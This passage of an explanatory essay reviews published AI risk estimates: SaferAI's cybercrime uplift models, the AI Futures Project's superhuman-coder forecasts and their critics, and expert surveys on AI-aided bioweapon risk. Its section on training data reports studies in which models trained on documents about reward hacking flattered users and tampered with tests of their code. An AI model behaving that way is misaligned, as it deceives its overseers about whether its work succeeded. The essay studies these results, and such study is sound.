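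The benchmarks also match the crimes only loosely. Neither one tests social engineering, which means manipulating people, yet the phishing model has the largest uplift of the nine for the AI systems of late 2025. That result depends on how much an estimator believes an AI system that is good at puzzles could also help with phishing emails. The team linked ransom negotiations to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles give some hint of how well an attacker can encrypt files. Several experts found it hard to infer negotiating skill from Cybench results, since a system that is excellent at coding may be no better than its predecessor at bargaining.

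### Nine experts and five simulated ones

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, the ransomware attack on a small or medium company. For every factor and level of AI capability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. The workshop was led by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

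The exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000. At that price, experts could have estimated all nine scenarios for about $90,000, which isn't much for research that might inform regulation. Finding enough people who understand both AI and cybercrime and have weeks to spare is probably harder than paying for the work.

Experts at the workshop disagreed in ways that a number alone would not have shown. Some thought that AI would draw new gangs into ransomware. Others replied that a lack of technical skill was not what kept newcomers out. LockBit, once the largest ransomware group, had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from anyone who wanted to become an affiliate, and an AI system does not help newcomers pay it.

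The answers varied in quality. The question was how far AI would raise the baseline, but one expert seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave a figure only a third as large. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should when so many colleagues disagree. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 for individual experts, so evidently only some of them took their colleagues' disagreement into account.

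For the other eight scenarios, the team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. In the ransomware scenario, which allowed a direct comparison with humans, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average and always within 15 per cent. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies the factors. For instance, if the simulated experts halved three of the four factors, the total would fall to an eighth. In the actual comparison, human estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated ones.

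The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this may be only because all five were personas of one language model, so their opinions were not independent. They sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI system than from a weaker one, although their instructions stated that the better system could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues conclude that results from the simulated experts may be consistently too low. Eight of the nine models are therefore best treated as demonstrations of the method.

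### Carrying the uncertainty through

Multiplying best guesses gives a single number without showing how uncertain it is, so the team built each scenario as a Bayesian network. The benchmark scores influence the number of attackers, the probability of passing each stage and the other quantities, which in turn determine the yearly damage.

The team converts each expert's best guess and range into a probability distribution. A program then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values together. In the invented example above, one draw might combine 60 gangs with a 3 per cent success rate, for a loss of $3.6 million, and the next might combine 140 gangs with 9 per cent, for $25.2 million. The program repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo sampling, to produce a spread of possible losses. It takes all the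 values in a draw from the same expert because someone who expects many attackers may also expect many successes. Mixing experts within a draw would make the extreme totals look rarer than any of them believed.

The table gives the published figures for the ransomware scenario. The estimates with AI come from 100,000 draws based on the simulated experts. Each cell shows the most likely value, followed by the 5th and 95th percentiles.

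| Factor | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.53m) |
| Total yearly damage | $102m (no range) | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

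The first two figures in the last row are not comparable, so their closeness does not show that the AI of late 2025 made no difference. The $102 million is the product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The paper's charts compare averages, and by that measure the risk rises.

The ranges in the table are very wide. With the AI of late 2025, the 95th percentile for total damage is about 200 times the 5th. The true uncertainty is probably even greater, because the simulated experts were more confident than the human ones.

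### What the models found

The AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were even higher for systems that master both benchmarks. SaferAI found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more.

They also worked out how much each factor contributed to the change in each scenario. Because the factors are multiplied together, they compared the logarithms of the factors' increases. In the invented example, the rise from 10 to 15 attempts accounts for 46 per cent of the change and the better success rate for 54 per cent. None of the four factors dominated across the nine models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts reasoned that gangs that attack more often are more likely to get caught.

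The pairs of models do not show clearly whether AI shifts attacks towards bigger victims. In the models, AI did not noticeably draw ransomware gangs towards large companies. It increased the number of attackers targeting large utilities relative to small ones, but successful attacks on large utilities increased by less.

For the espionage model and the model of ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell when attackers used the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts explained that an unreliable tool might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. This is plausible, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For example, if the baseline for a factor is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 100, the team's averaging formula for quantities (the lowest value, plus four times the most likely value, plus the highest, all divided by six) gives 23.5. If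 a simulated expert then says that AI raises the most likely value to 11 but gives a range of only 5 to 20, the average drops by about half, to 11.5, even though the expert predicted an increase.

The same effect could have reduced the uplift in the other seven models. It arises because the baselines and the AI estimates come from different kinds of estimator, which tend to estimate differently, so part of each comparison reflects that difference rather than the effect of AI. Using the same estimators for both would be an obvious remedy.

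### Numbers as an invitation to disagree

Murray and colleagues argue in their methodology paper that published numbers let experts pinpoint their disagreements and also make a forecast easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and nothing of the sort happens, it clearly needs revision, whereas a forecast of a "significant" increase fits almost any outcome.

SaferAI's precedent is WASH-1400, a study of reactor safety that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Regulators had argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident, but by 1966 experts had realised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach them. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was very unlikely, which required probabilities. The study drew fierce criticism, and in 1979 the commission partly rejected its findings. But the study had found that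 much of the danger came from apparently minor faults rather than the dramatic failures that had preoccupied regulators, and the accident at Three Mile Island, later in 1979, began with faults of that kind. The commission later adopted numerical safety goals, including a limit of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

This is good evidence that a study with disputed numbers can still be worth publishing. However, Three Mile Island mainly vindicated the study's account of how accidents happen, which is closer to structure than to parameters. The analogy is also limited because attackers and defenders, unlike reactor valves, might change their behaviour in response to a published study. Nor can anyone compel a ransomware gang to report its failures, the way a nuclear regulator can compel power companies to hand over records of faults.

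Two of the ransomware model's estimates are open to criticism. Its figure of 40 per cent for gangs that both steal and encrypt data comes from one of several conflicting sources. Another found data theft in 83 per cent of ransomware cases. If all of those cases also involved encryption, the model's estimates of the number of gangs and the damage would both double. The model also implies about 13 successful attacks per gang each year, whereas the paper's figures for LockBit (some 2,500 victims in four years, shared among 190 affiliates) come to about three a year per affiliate. The paper treats such figures as successes per person, but some affiliates are whole gangs. If most were, the model would overstate the damage by a factor of about four.

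The models are published in enough detail to reveal an error that no one could have found from a summary or a diagram. To represent the AI of late 2025 in the human estimates, the team chose a BountyBench task that the text ranks 13th, just below the cut-off of 14, but the full ranking puts the same task 16th. Under its own rule, the team should have used the next easiest task that the human experts had considered, which is ranked third. The human estimate of current uplift would then presumably have been lower.

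### Fabien Roger's objection

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger publicly questioned whether SaferAI needed to ask these small questions. He suspected that experts would predict the total damage better if they were given a description of the AI system and asked for the total directly. His main reason was that the formula leaves out how people react. More criminals will join in if attacks become very profitable. As losses mount, companies will improve their defences and governments may step in. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

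In the invented example, AI raised the yearly damage from $10 million to $24 million, with the number of gangs fixed at 100. If higher profits attracted another 50 gangs, the damage would rise to $36 million. If companies instead improved their defences until only 5 per cent of attacks succeeded, as before, it would fall to $15 million. The formula includes neither reaction, although these changes of $12 million and $9 million are large compared with the $14 million that AI added.

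SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and agree on them more readily. It cited a standard textbook on the subject, which refers to studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down led to better estimates. SaferAI conceded that these studies might not apply to its own kind of model. A single total would also not show which part of an attack to defend against.

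Roger thought that easier agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every component but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the components fit together, and using the organisers' model hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that people who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, and that narrow questions help to rule this out. But it agreed that the models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static. It hoped to try both methods in future and use the direct estimates to check the detailed ones.

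Roger's argument about prediction is stronger, at least until SaferAI runs that comparison. A model with fixed defences and a fixed response to profit is unlikely to forecast the cost of cybercrime several years ahead. SaferAI has a good case that its models help with diagnosis, because a defender who wants to know what to fix needs to see the components. Roger favoured asking experts to explain their estimates, using explicit models where they helped, because this makes the estimates easier to audit.

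The exchange supports the case for publishing numbers less than it seems to, because Roger objected only to the structure and disputed none of the parameters. He could have made the same objections if SaferAI had published only the formula and a list of factors. SaferAI also did not change any estimates in response.

### Direct estimates and broad bands

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study by the AI policy research centre GovAI, gives some idea of what Roger's alternative looks like in practice. It covers worms, which are programs that spread between computers by themselves, and focuses on those that destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. The researchers built a model from attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. They also ran a pilot survey that asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters directly about outcomes.

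The survey asked for the probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. The median answer roughly tripled when respondents were asked to assume that AI had made the crucial capability widely available. The median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Based on the survey and its other evidence, GovAI concluded that the extra damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year if AI gave this capability to a quarter of moderately skilled attackers. Because the two conditions differ, comparing the figures cannot show whether direct questions produce higher or lower estimates than detailed ones. GovAI also points out that the sample was small.

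GovAI's question about a $10 billion attack has an advantage for rare disasters, because SaferAI's experts estimate averages, and most people find it hard to allow for a one-in-a-hundred catastrophe when they do that. Murray and colleagues list this among their limitations and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that damage will exceed a certain amount. A respondent to GovAI's survey could also take into account that companies would rush to repair their software after the first outbreak, but a single number makes it harder to tell whether respondents did so.

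*Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), multiplies the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. Murray and colleagues call the method semi-quantitative because assessors choose bands that span orders of magnitude, rather than precise numbers, and combine likelihood and severity in a matrix with ten levels of risk.

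Broad bands suit limited evidence, but they hide changes that matter. A band from $10 million to $100 million would not show the hypothetical increase from $10 million to $24 million, or the effect of a security measure that reversed it. SaferAI's range for ransomware with the AI of late 2025, however, runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion. It would touch four of these tenfold bands, so reporting only one would imply more certainty than SaferAI's model supports. Precise numbers are useful for comparing scenarios and finding disagreements, as long as people quote them with their ranges.

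### Checking the models against real harm

SaferAI has not yet compared the models with data on real incidents, though it plans to. The methodology paper calls the approach "validated through extensive application" to cybercrime, but applying a method does not show that its results are correct. The comparison between human and simulated experts does not show this either, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

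The baseline model for ransomware comes closest to having an outside check. Its numbers imply that the ten gangs collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. The team assumed that these gangs contain 100 of the world's roughly 3,000 ransomware affiliates and that all affiliates earn about the same, which gives a worldwide total of $600 million. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, put actual ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The two totals are encouragingly close, but the figure of 3,000 affiliates is a guess from the same model. The check also covers only ransoms, which make up about a fifth of the damage. The team took the larger part, recovery costs, from a survey that asked companies about their most serious attack, so the estimate may be too high.

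Checking the effect of AI will be harder. Official statistics do not count ransomware attacks by gangs of ten that exploit software flaws at companies with 75 to 250 employees. Even if they did, a range spanning a factor of 200 would fit almost any total. The increase over the baseline would be better to test, but ransom payments vary widely from year to year for other reasons, such as police raids, and defenders are adopting AI too. The models also assume that attackers can get around an AI developer's safeguards. If losses were lower than predicted, it would be hard to tell whether the estimates were wrong or the safeguards had worked.

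The models' "current" AI dates from October 2025, when the best available score on Cybench was 55 per cent. The setting for systems that master both benchmarks was meant to describe future AI, but it is now probably more relevant than the "current" setting. The models offer no guidance on systems more capable than that, because a benchmark cannot distinguish between systems that solve every task in it.

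### What SaferAI has released and who could misuse it

Besides the results and the ransomware baseline, SaferAI's first release included summaries of the reasons that human and simulated experts gave. SaferAI has since released the code that runs the simulated experts and has promised to release all nine fully estimated models. Murray and colleagues discuss twenty limitations of their work, from poor data to the choice of benchmarks, but these do not include the possibility that it could help attackers.

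That omission is odd, because one of SaferAI's outputs ranks the points at which attacks fail. The ranking uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability of passing a stage. A stage that attackers always pass scores zero, and the score grows as success becomes less likely. Dividing a stage's score by the total for the whole attack gives its share of the difficulty. Under the baseline best guesses for ransomware, execution accounts for about 25 per cent, initial access for 19 per cent and impact for 8 per cent.

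Defenders can use such a ranking to decide where to spend money, and the changes it predicts may be even more useful. According to SaferAI, privilege escalation is a bigger obstacle than lateral movement for gangs without AI, but the order reverses once they use the AI of late 2025. A company might therefore invest in dividing up its network so that intruders cannot easily move between parts of it. The difference may be too small to rely on, though. The baseline best guesses for the two stages are 70 and 65 per cent, which would make lateral movement the bigger obstacle even without AI. Presumably the ranking differs because it takes the full ranges into account.

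An experienced gang would learn almost nothing from SaferAI's ranking of attack stages. It already knows where its own attacks fail, in more detail than a model of an average gang attacking an average company could provide. The stages and the sources behind the baseline are public, and other researchers have published similar rankings. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), for example, analysed more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks and identified the stages that require the most resources from attackers. The only part of SaferAI's ranking that might be new to a criminal is where AI helps, but a gang can find that out by trying AI in its own attacks. The simulated estimates come from a commercial chatbot that the gang could query itself.

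Publishing the sabotage models calls for more caution than publishing the ransomware model, because few people have experience of such attacks and an estimate could add more to what an attacker already knows. The summaries of these two models name real electricity companies as typical targets and outline how an attack might proceed. They draw on documented past attacks, which limits the harm, but a description of the company's size and defences would have served the model as well as a name. GovAI's study raises a similar concern because it identifies a single capability as the main obstacle to a destructive worm. The benefit is clearer there, since AI companies cannot test for a dangerous capability without knowing which one to look for.

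## The AI Futures Project's interactive forecasting models

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, forecasts when AI systems will acquire certain abilities, whereas SaferAI's models take a system's abilities as given and estimate the harm that criminals could do with them. The group's forecasts don't estimate damage, so they could only be one part of a risk model. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and then may kill everyone, depending on what governments do. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. The story came with five research supplements, including a forecast with public code.

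### How the 2025 model worked

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI system that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every engineer it employs.

The simpler of their two methods extends a trend in "time horizons". METR, which measures what AI systems can do, defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a given success rate. In early 2025 the best public system had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent success. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. They then guessed how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years, partly because METR's tasks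 are tidier than real ones.

Each forecaster assigned a 40 to 45 per cent probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. In that case, *n* doublings take a total of 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The table shows the effect of this assumption before any other adjustment.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
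|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (250 hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (20,000 hours) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

With steady doublings, the disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic is worth more than two years. With shrinking ones it is worth eight months.

The program also accounts for AI systems speeding up the research that improves them. Like SaferAI's models, it uses Monte Carlo sampling to handle uncertain inputs, and it produces a spread of dates. Lifland's inputs gave a median date of August 2027 and an 80 per cent range from October 2025 to 2039.

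The second method, which Lifland trusted more, starts with a forecast of when AI systems will master RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for each remaining gap, such as working in very large codebases or without automatic feedback. This gave him a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, which he moved to 2030 to allow for factors the models had missed. He considered 2027 one of the most likely single years for a superhuman coder to arrive, but he did not think one would probably arrive by then.

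### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which is almost as long as the original. It mainly criticizes the superexponential curve. The formula above can never exceed 45 months, however large *n* becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting point and whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. Beyond that date the equation returns complex numbers. A Reddit user had already started the simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the median arrival date was still 2035.

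An equation that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation for a few years, but using it requires some other justification, and titotal found little. He fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and the fits were almost equally good. One curve gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. The 11 data points were too few to show which was right.

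The code revealed other problems:

- The write-up fits a curve to past RE-Bench scores to predict when AI will master the benchmark. The program never uses this fit. The forecasters typed in their own dates, which were quite different.
- The "exponential" option is also superexponential, because the program adds research speed-ups to every option.
- A graph that the group had circulated as its prediction did not come from the model. Its caption had each doubling getting 15 per cent easier, while the code used 10 per cent.
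- Run backwards, the equation for research speed-ups implies that AI progress in 2025 was about 66 per cent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the help that researchers had received from AI was 3 to 30 per cent.

Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group's forecasts. He agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and apologised. He dropped one argument for superexponential growth, which titotal had shown was, if anything, an argument against it, and accepted that the model perhaps should not include the RE-Bench step. The group paid titotal $500.

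They did not change their position on the central questions. Lifland defended adjusting numbers by intuition, arguing that there is too little data to forecast AI without it. He still found superexponential growth plausible because he thought going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks was probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He also thought a flawed model was worth publishing if it was the "least bad" one available, since it let people like titotal see where the estimates came from.

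Some of this defence is fair. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, which welcomes the substance of the critique, argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. He prefers curves that fit the record, but the trend could still change. However, a reader who sees a fitted curve next to a forecast will assume that the curve produced the forecast. The AI 2027 authors could have used their intuition and said so plainly, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer to that effect.

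### The bug behind the backward run

The reply gave the least attention to the section on research speed-ups, which turned out to matter more than most of the points it did discuss. Lifland wrote that they had not had time to study the section closely and probably would not.

In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in that part of the code. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives, the program has to fill in the multipliers between. The code was meant to interpolate the *extra* speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. It interpolated the whole multiplier instead and got 3.06. This overstated how much AI systems would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, and made the median about nine months earlier.

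The same mistake explains the odd result titotal got when he ran the equation backwards. Under the intended formula, the multiplier could never fall below 1, because the extra speed shrinks towards zero further back in time. Under the formula in the code, it falls to about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing researchers down. So titotal had published a symptom of the bug six months before the authors announced the error, but he attributed the result to an unjustified equation rather than a programming mistake.

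### The interactive successor

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), an interactive scenario tool on a public website. Users can adjust the most influential parameters with sliders and switch off parts of the model with checkboxes. The group tells visitors that only some of the values rest on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

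The calculation has three stages. The first estimates when an "automated coder" could replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. It uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) this would take. Effective compute grows as the company buys chips and improves its algorithms, and better AI speeds up the work on algorithms. The second stage adds "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and runs until AI matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence or run short of computing power. The calculation produces a spread of dates for each milestone.

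The model still assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last, but visitors can change this. When Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential trend in his own settings with an exponential one and changed nothing else, the forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, to match recent progress, the forecast became 2030. Neither choice is obviously wrong, and he said he was not sure that the other settings should stay fixed.

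Thomas Kwa ran a wider test in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He found that changing only the parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon gets could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizons were too poorly defined to determine that parameter, so he built a model without them, using 8 parameters instead of the original's 33. His median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research was 2032, and he concluded that the original model's results were fairly robust to simplification.

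That agreement is mildly reassuring about the models' details but much less so about their foundations. Kwa spent about 15 hours on his model, started from the AI Futures Project's design, and took his inputs from other forecasting models and from asking around. He also assumed that computing power and algorithms would keep improving quickly for several years, the assumption that sceptics dispute. To show what one could argue from METR's data, titotal drew six curves, one of which levelled off and never reached a superhuman coder. Kwa doubted that anyone could test his model on earlier years, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

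### How the forecasts moved

The new model's median date for the same superhuman coder milestone was about five years later than the old time-horizon method's. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from partly automated research, including the bug. It attributes one year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and new parameter values. The group says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

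The forecasters' personal estimates changed less, because they had never fully trusted the first model. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI system that matches top experts at almost all mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
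|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed direction, moving Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. A further update, delayed by work on other publications that summer, moved the dates slightly earlier again. In it, the project reports having a better model, better evidence and somewhat more confidence.

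It is reasonable for a forecast to move back and forth by a year or two as evidence comes in. The five-year jump is more awkward, because most of it came from changes that the authors could in principle have made before publication. Even so, the new median of about 2032 is well within the range of 2025 to 2039 from Lifland's first simulation, so anyone who had planned around that range would have had little to change.

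### Who did the checking

This is the clearest case so far of publication leading outsiders to find errors. The first large correction came in May 2025, before titotal's article, when Lifland revised both methods after suggestions from Peter Johnson, who was not an author. The most important change allowed for diminishing returns, because software improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The revisions moved the median by 18 months in one method and 15 in the other. After further corrections in the summer, and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down, Lifland moved his own AGI date from 2031 to 2033.

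Without the code, a careful reader could still have noticed the missing diminishing returns from a description of the model and derived the 45-month limit from one sentence in the write-up. But the write-up gave the impression that the program used the RE-Bench fit, and only the code showed that it did not. The interpolation bug was partly visible in the write-up, which described the rate of progress as rising exponentially from its starting value to its final one, as it did in the faulty code. A reader could have questioned that formula without opening the code, but could not have known that the authors had meant a different one.

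Few people did the checking, and they were unpaid apart from the $500. The authors had said that hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027* before publication, although some saw only parts of it, and these problems remained. Another outsider ran the code and set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. In *The practical value of flawed models*, the same person admits that they missed just how odd the curve was, as well as several other faults that titotal found. The program had only about 300 lines. Its successor is much larger, and checking it properly would take more work than someone could do in their spare evenings.

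The forecast's fame also seems to have helped expose its mistakes. By his own account, titotal had been happy to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, and looked at the code only because the story kept spreading. A little-known model of the same quality might still contain all these mistakes. Critics make mistakes too. At first, titotal accused the forecasters of leaving a parameter out of their write-up, but he withdrew the charge after finding the parameter in a table.

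### Whether the corrections reached readers

Lifland put his revised model on the website without announcing it, and later apologised for that. The circulated graph gave one AI system a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. The group fixed this in later versions, but the original stayed on the *AI 2027* site. The forecast's own page now has dated notes on what changed, but people who had read the story once, or watched a video about it, had no reason to go back.

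When the successor came out, news outlets covered the correction. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opened with the claim that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". He had moved to later dates, but the AI Futures Project complained that several outlets, including the Guardian, the Independent and the Washington Post, had compared the old *most likely* year with a new *median*. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as this one does, the median is later than the most likely year, so the comparison made the change look larger than it was.

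The same outlets mistook the dates on the new website for Kokotajlo's opinion, although the default was labeled in the corner as Lifland's settings. The group later made Kokotajlo's settings the default, which was probably more effective than a longer label. It also conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently, so the journalists were not solely to blame.

There is less evidence about officials. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the US vice president, JD Vance, read *AI 2027*. This shows that the story reached the White House, but not that any forecast date or range influenced a decision. The July 2026 essay that Axios was covering proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, so the group's forecasts now come from an organization that is also promoting a policy.

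### The argument from false precision

Some critics think that better code and clearer labels would not solve the main problem. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A car insurer can calculate a probability from past accidents, and a physicist can sometimes derive one from a well-tested theory. Neither method works for extinction by AI, because there are no past cases and no theory of how societies and future machines will interact. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and writing it as a percentage makes it look like a measurement. A forecaster's good record on elections doesn't help much, because nobody can check a record on events that happen once or never.

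In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal gives an example of how data can mislead estimates of extinction risk. Extending the trend in deaths caused by AI, as analysts do for terrorist attacks, would give a very low chance of extinction, but that figure would reflect present technology rather than the future technology people worry about.

Forecasters reply that a government relies on an estimate of a danger even if it refuses to write one down. If it spends nothing on the danger, it is acting as though the danger were small or impossible to prevent. Writing down a number at least lets others object to it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, which makes sense only if one thinks an invasion is very unlikely. They also make a forecast when they argue that restricting AI development could increase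 existential risk.

The reply succeeds against a complete ban on estimates, but it doesn't show that any particular number deserves weight. If credible estimates run from well under 1 per cent to 20 per cent, a policy that makes sense only at 15 per cent has very weak support. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile across the whole range. In his critique of AI 2027, titotal similarly recommends plans that can withstand extreme uncertainty about how AI develops.

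Their objection is weaker against the AI Futures Project's dates than against probabilities of extinction. If no automated coder exists in 2035, the early medians will clearly have been wrong, and intermediate trends can provide evidence against them sooner. The dates still depend heavily on judgement, which users can see by moving the sliders in the successor model.

### Stories as training data

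A forecast date is no use to a criminal, but publishing forecasts raises a more unusual concern. Developers train language models on internet text, which includes stories about AI systems that deceive their makers. A model trained on enough of these stories might learn to behave the same way, so a published warning could help cause the behavior it describes.

Researchers at Anthropic tested part of this idea in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu and colleagues, 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was for. The team generated one set of documents claiming that Anthropic's Claude often does this, and another claiming that it doesn't. Neither set included worked examples of the behaviour. Models trained on the first set became more inclined to flatter users, and occasionally tampered with the tests meant to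 check their code. Further training of the kind developers give commercial systems removed the most serious behaviour.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examined the first and longest stage of training. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on text containing different amounts of discussion about AI behaviour. They then asked the models to choose between acceptable and harmful actions in a range of situations. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made harmful choices more common, but extra documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, cutting the rate from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these differences but did not remove them.

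Both experiments deliberately used large amounts of synthetic documents, so neither measures the effect of a single story such as *AI 2027* among all the other text in a training set. Choosing an answer to a test question is also very different from carrying out a harmful plan. If the effect also occurs in the largest systems, developers are better placed than authors to address it, because they can filter out the stories or add accounts of AI systems that behave well.

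## Estimates of AI-aided biological attack risk

The reasoning behind a biological risk estimate can be more dangerous to publish than the estimate itself. Knowing that a human-caused epidemic has a 0.3 per cent chance of happening in a given year does not help an attacker, but a virologist's explanation of that figure might describe the obstacles that stop most attempts and hint at ways round them. Researchers in this field therefore often publish totals and withhold details, whereas SaferAI published its experts' ransomware estimates with summaries of their reasons.

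The XPT was a forecasting tournament on global catastrophes with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers kept questions about catastrophic pathogens out of the main tournament because they feared that debate and written rationales would create information hazards. Participants answered those questions in separate surveys that collected only numbers. This meant no rationales could leak, but readers cannot tell whether two people who both answered 1 per cent were worried about the same thing.

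### What experts estimated in 2025

The largest survey on AI and biological weapons so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how the answer would change if AI systems acquired certain abilities or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards. These are the median experts' answers:

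| Assumption | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The baseline amounts to roughly one such epidemic every 330 years, and an annual risk of 1.5 per cent amounts to one every 67 years. The safeguards are demanding, because AI companies would have to keep their leading models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and stop users from tricking the models into giving harmful answers. Major economies would also have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would undo about nine-tenths of the increase. Legislators can use that finding without learning anything about how to make a virus.

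In the second and third rows, the median expert gave a slightly lower figure for an AI system that lets half of all amateurs make a virus than for one that does well on a test. This is surprising because the first system sounds more dangerous. The medians alone can't explain the difference. The experts may have taken the test score as a sign of wider abilities, or the gap may be noise from a small sample.

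The test in the table is the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. Most respondents expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Respondents who expected this result in the 2030s were probably imagining a much more capable system than o3. On hearing the news, they might reasonably decide that the test was easier than they had thought, rather than that an epidemic was more likely, so the experts' real estimate is not necessarily now 1.5 per cent.

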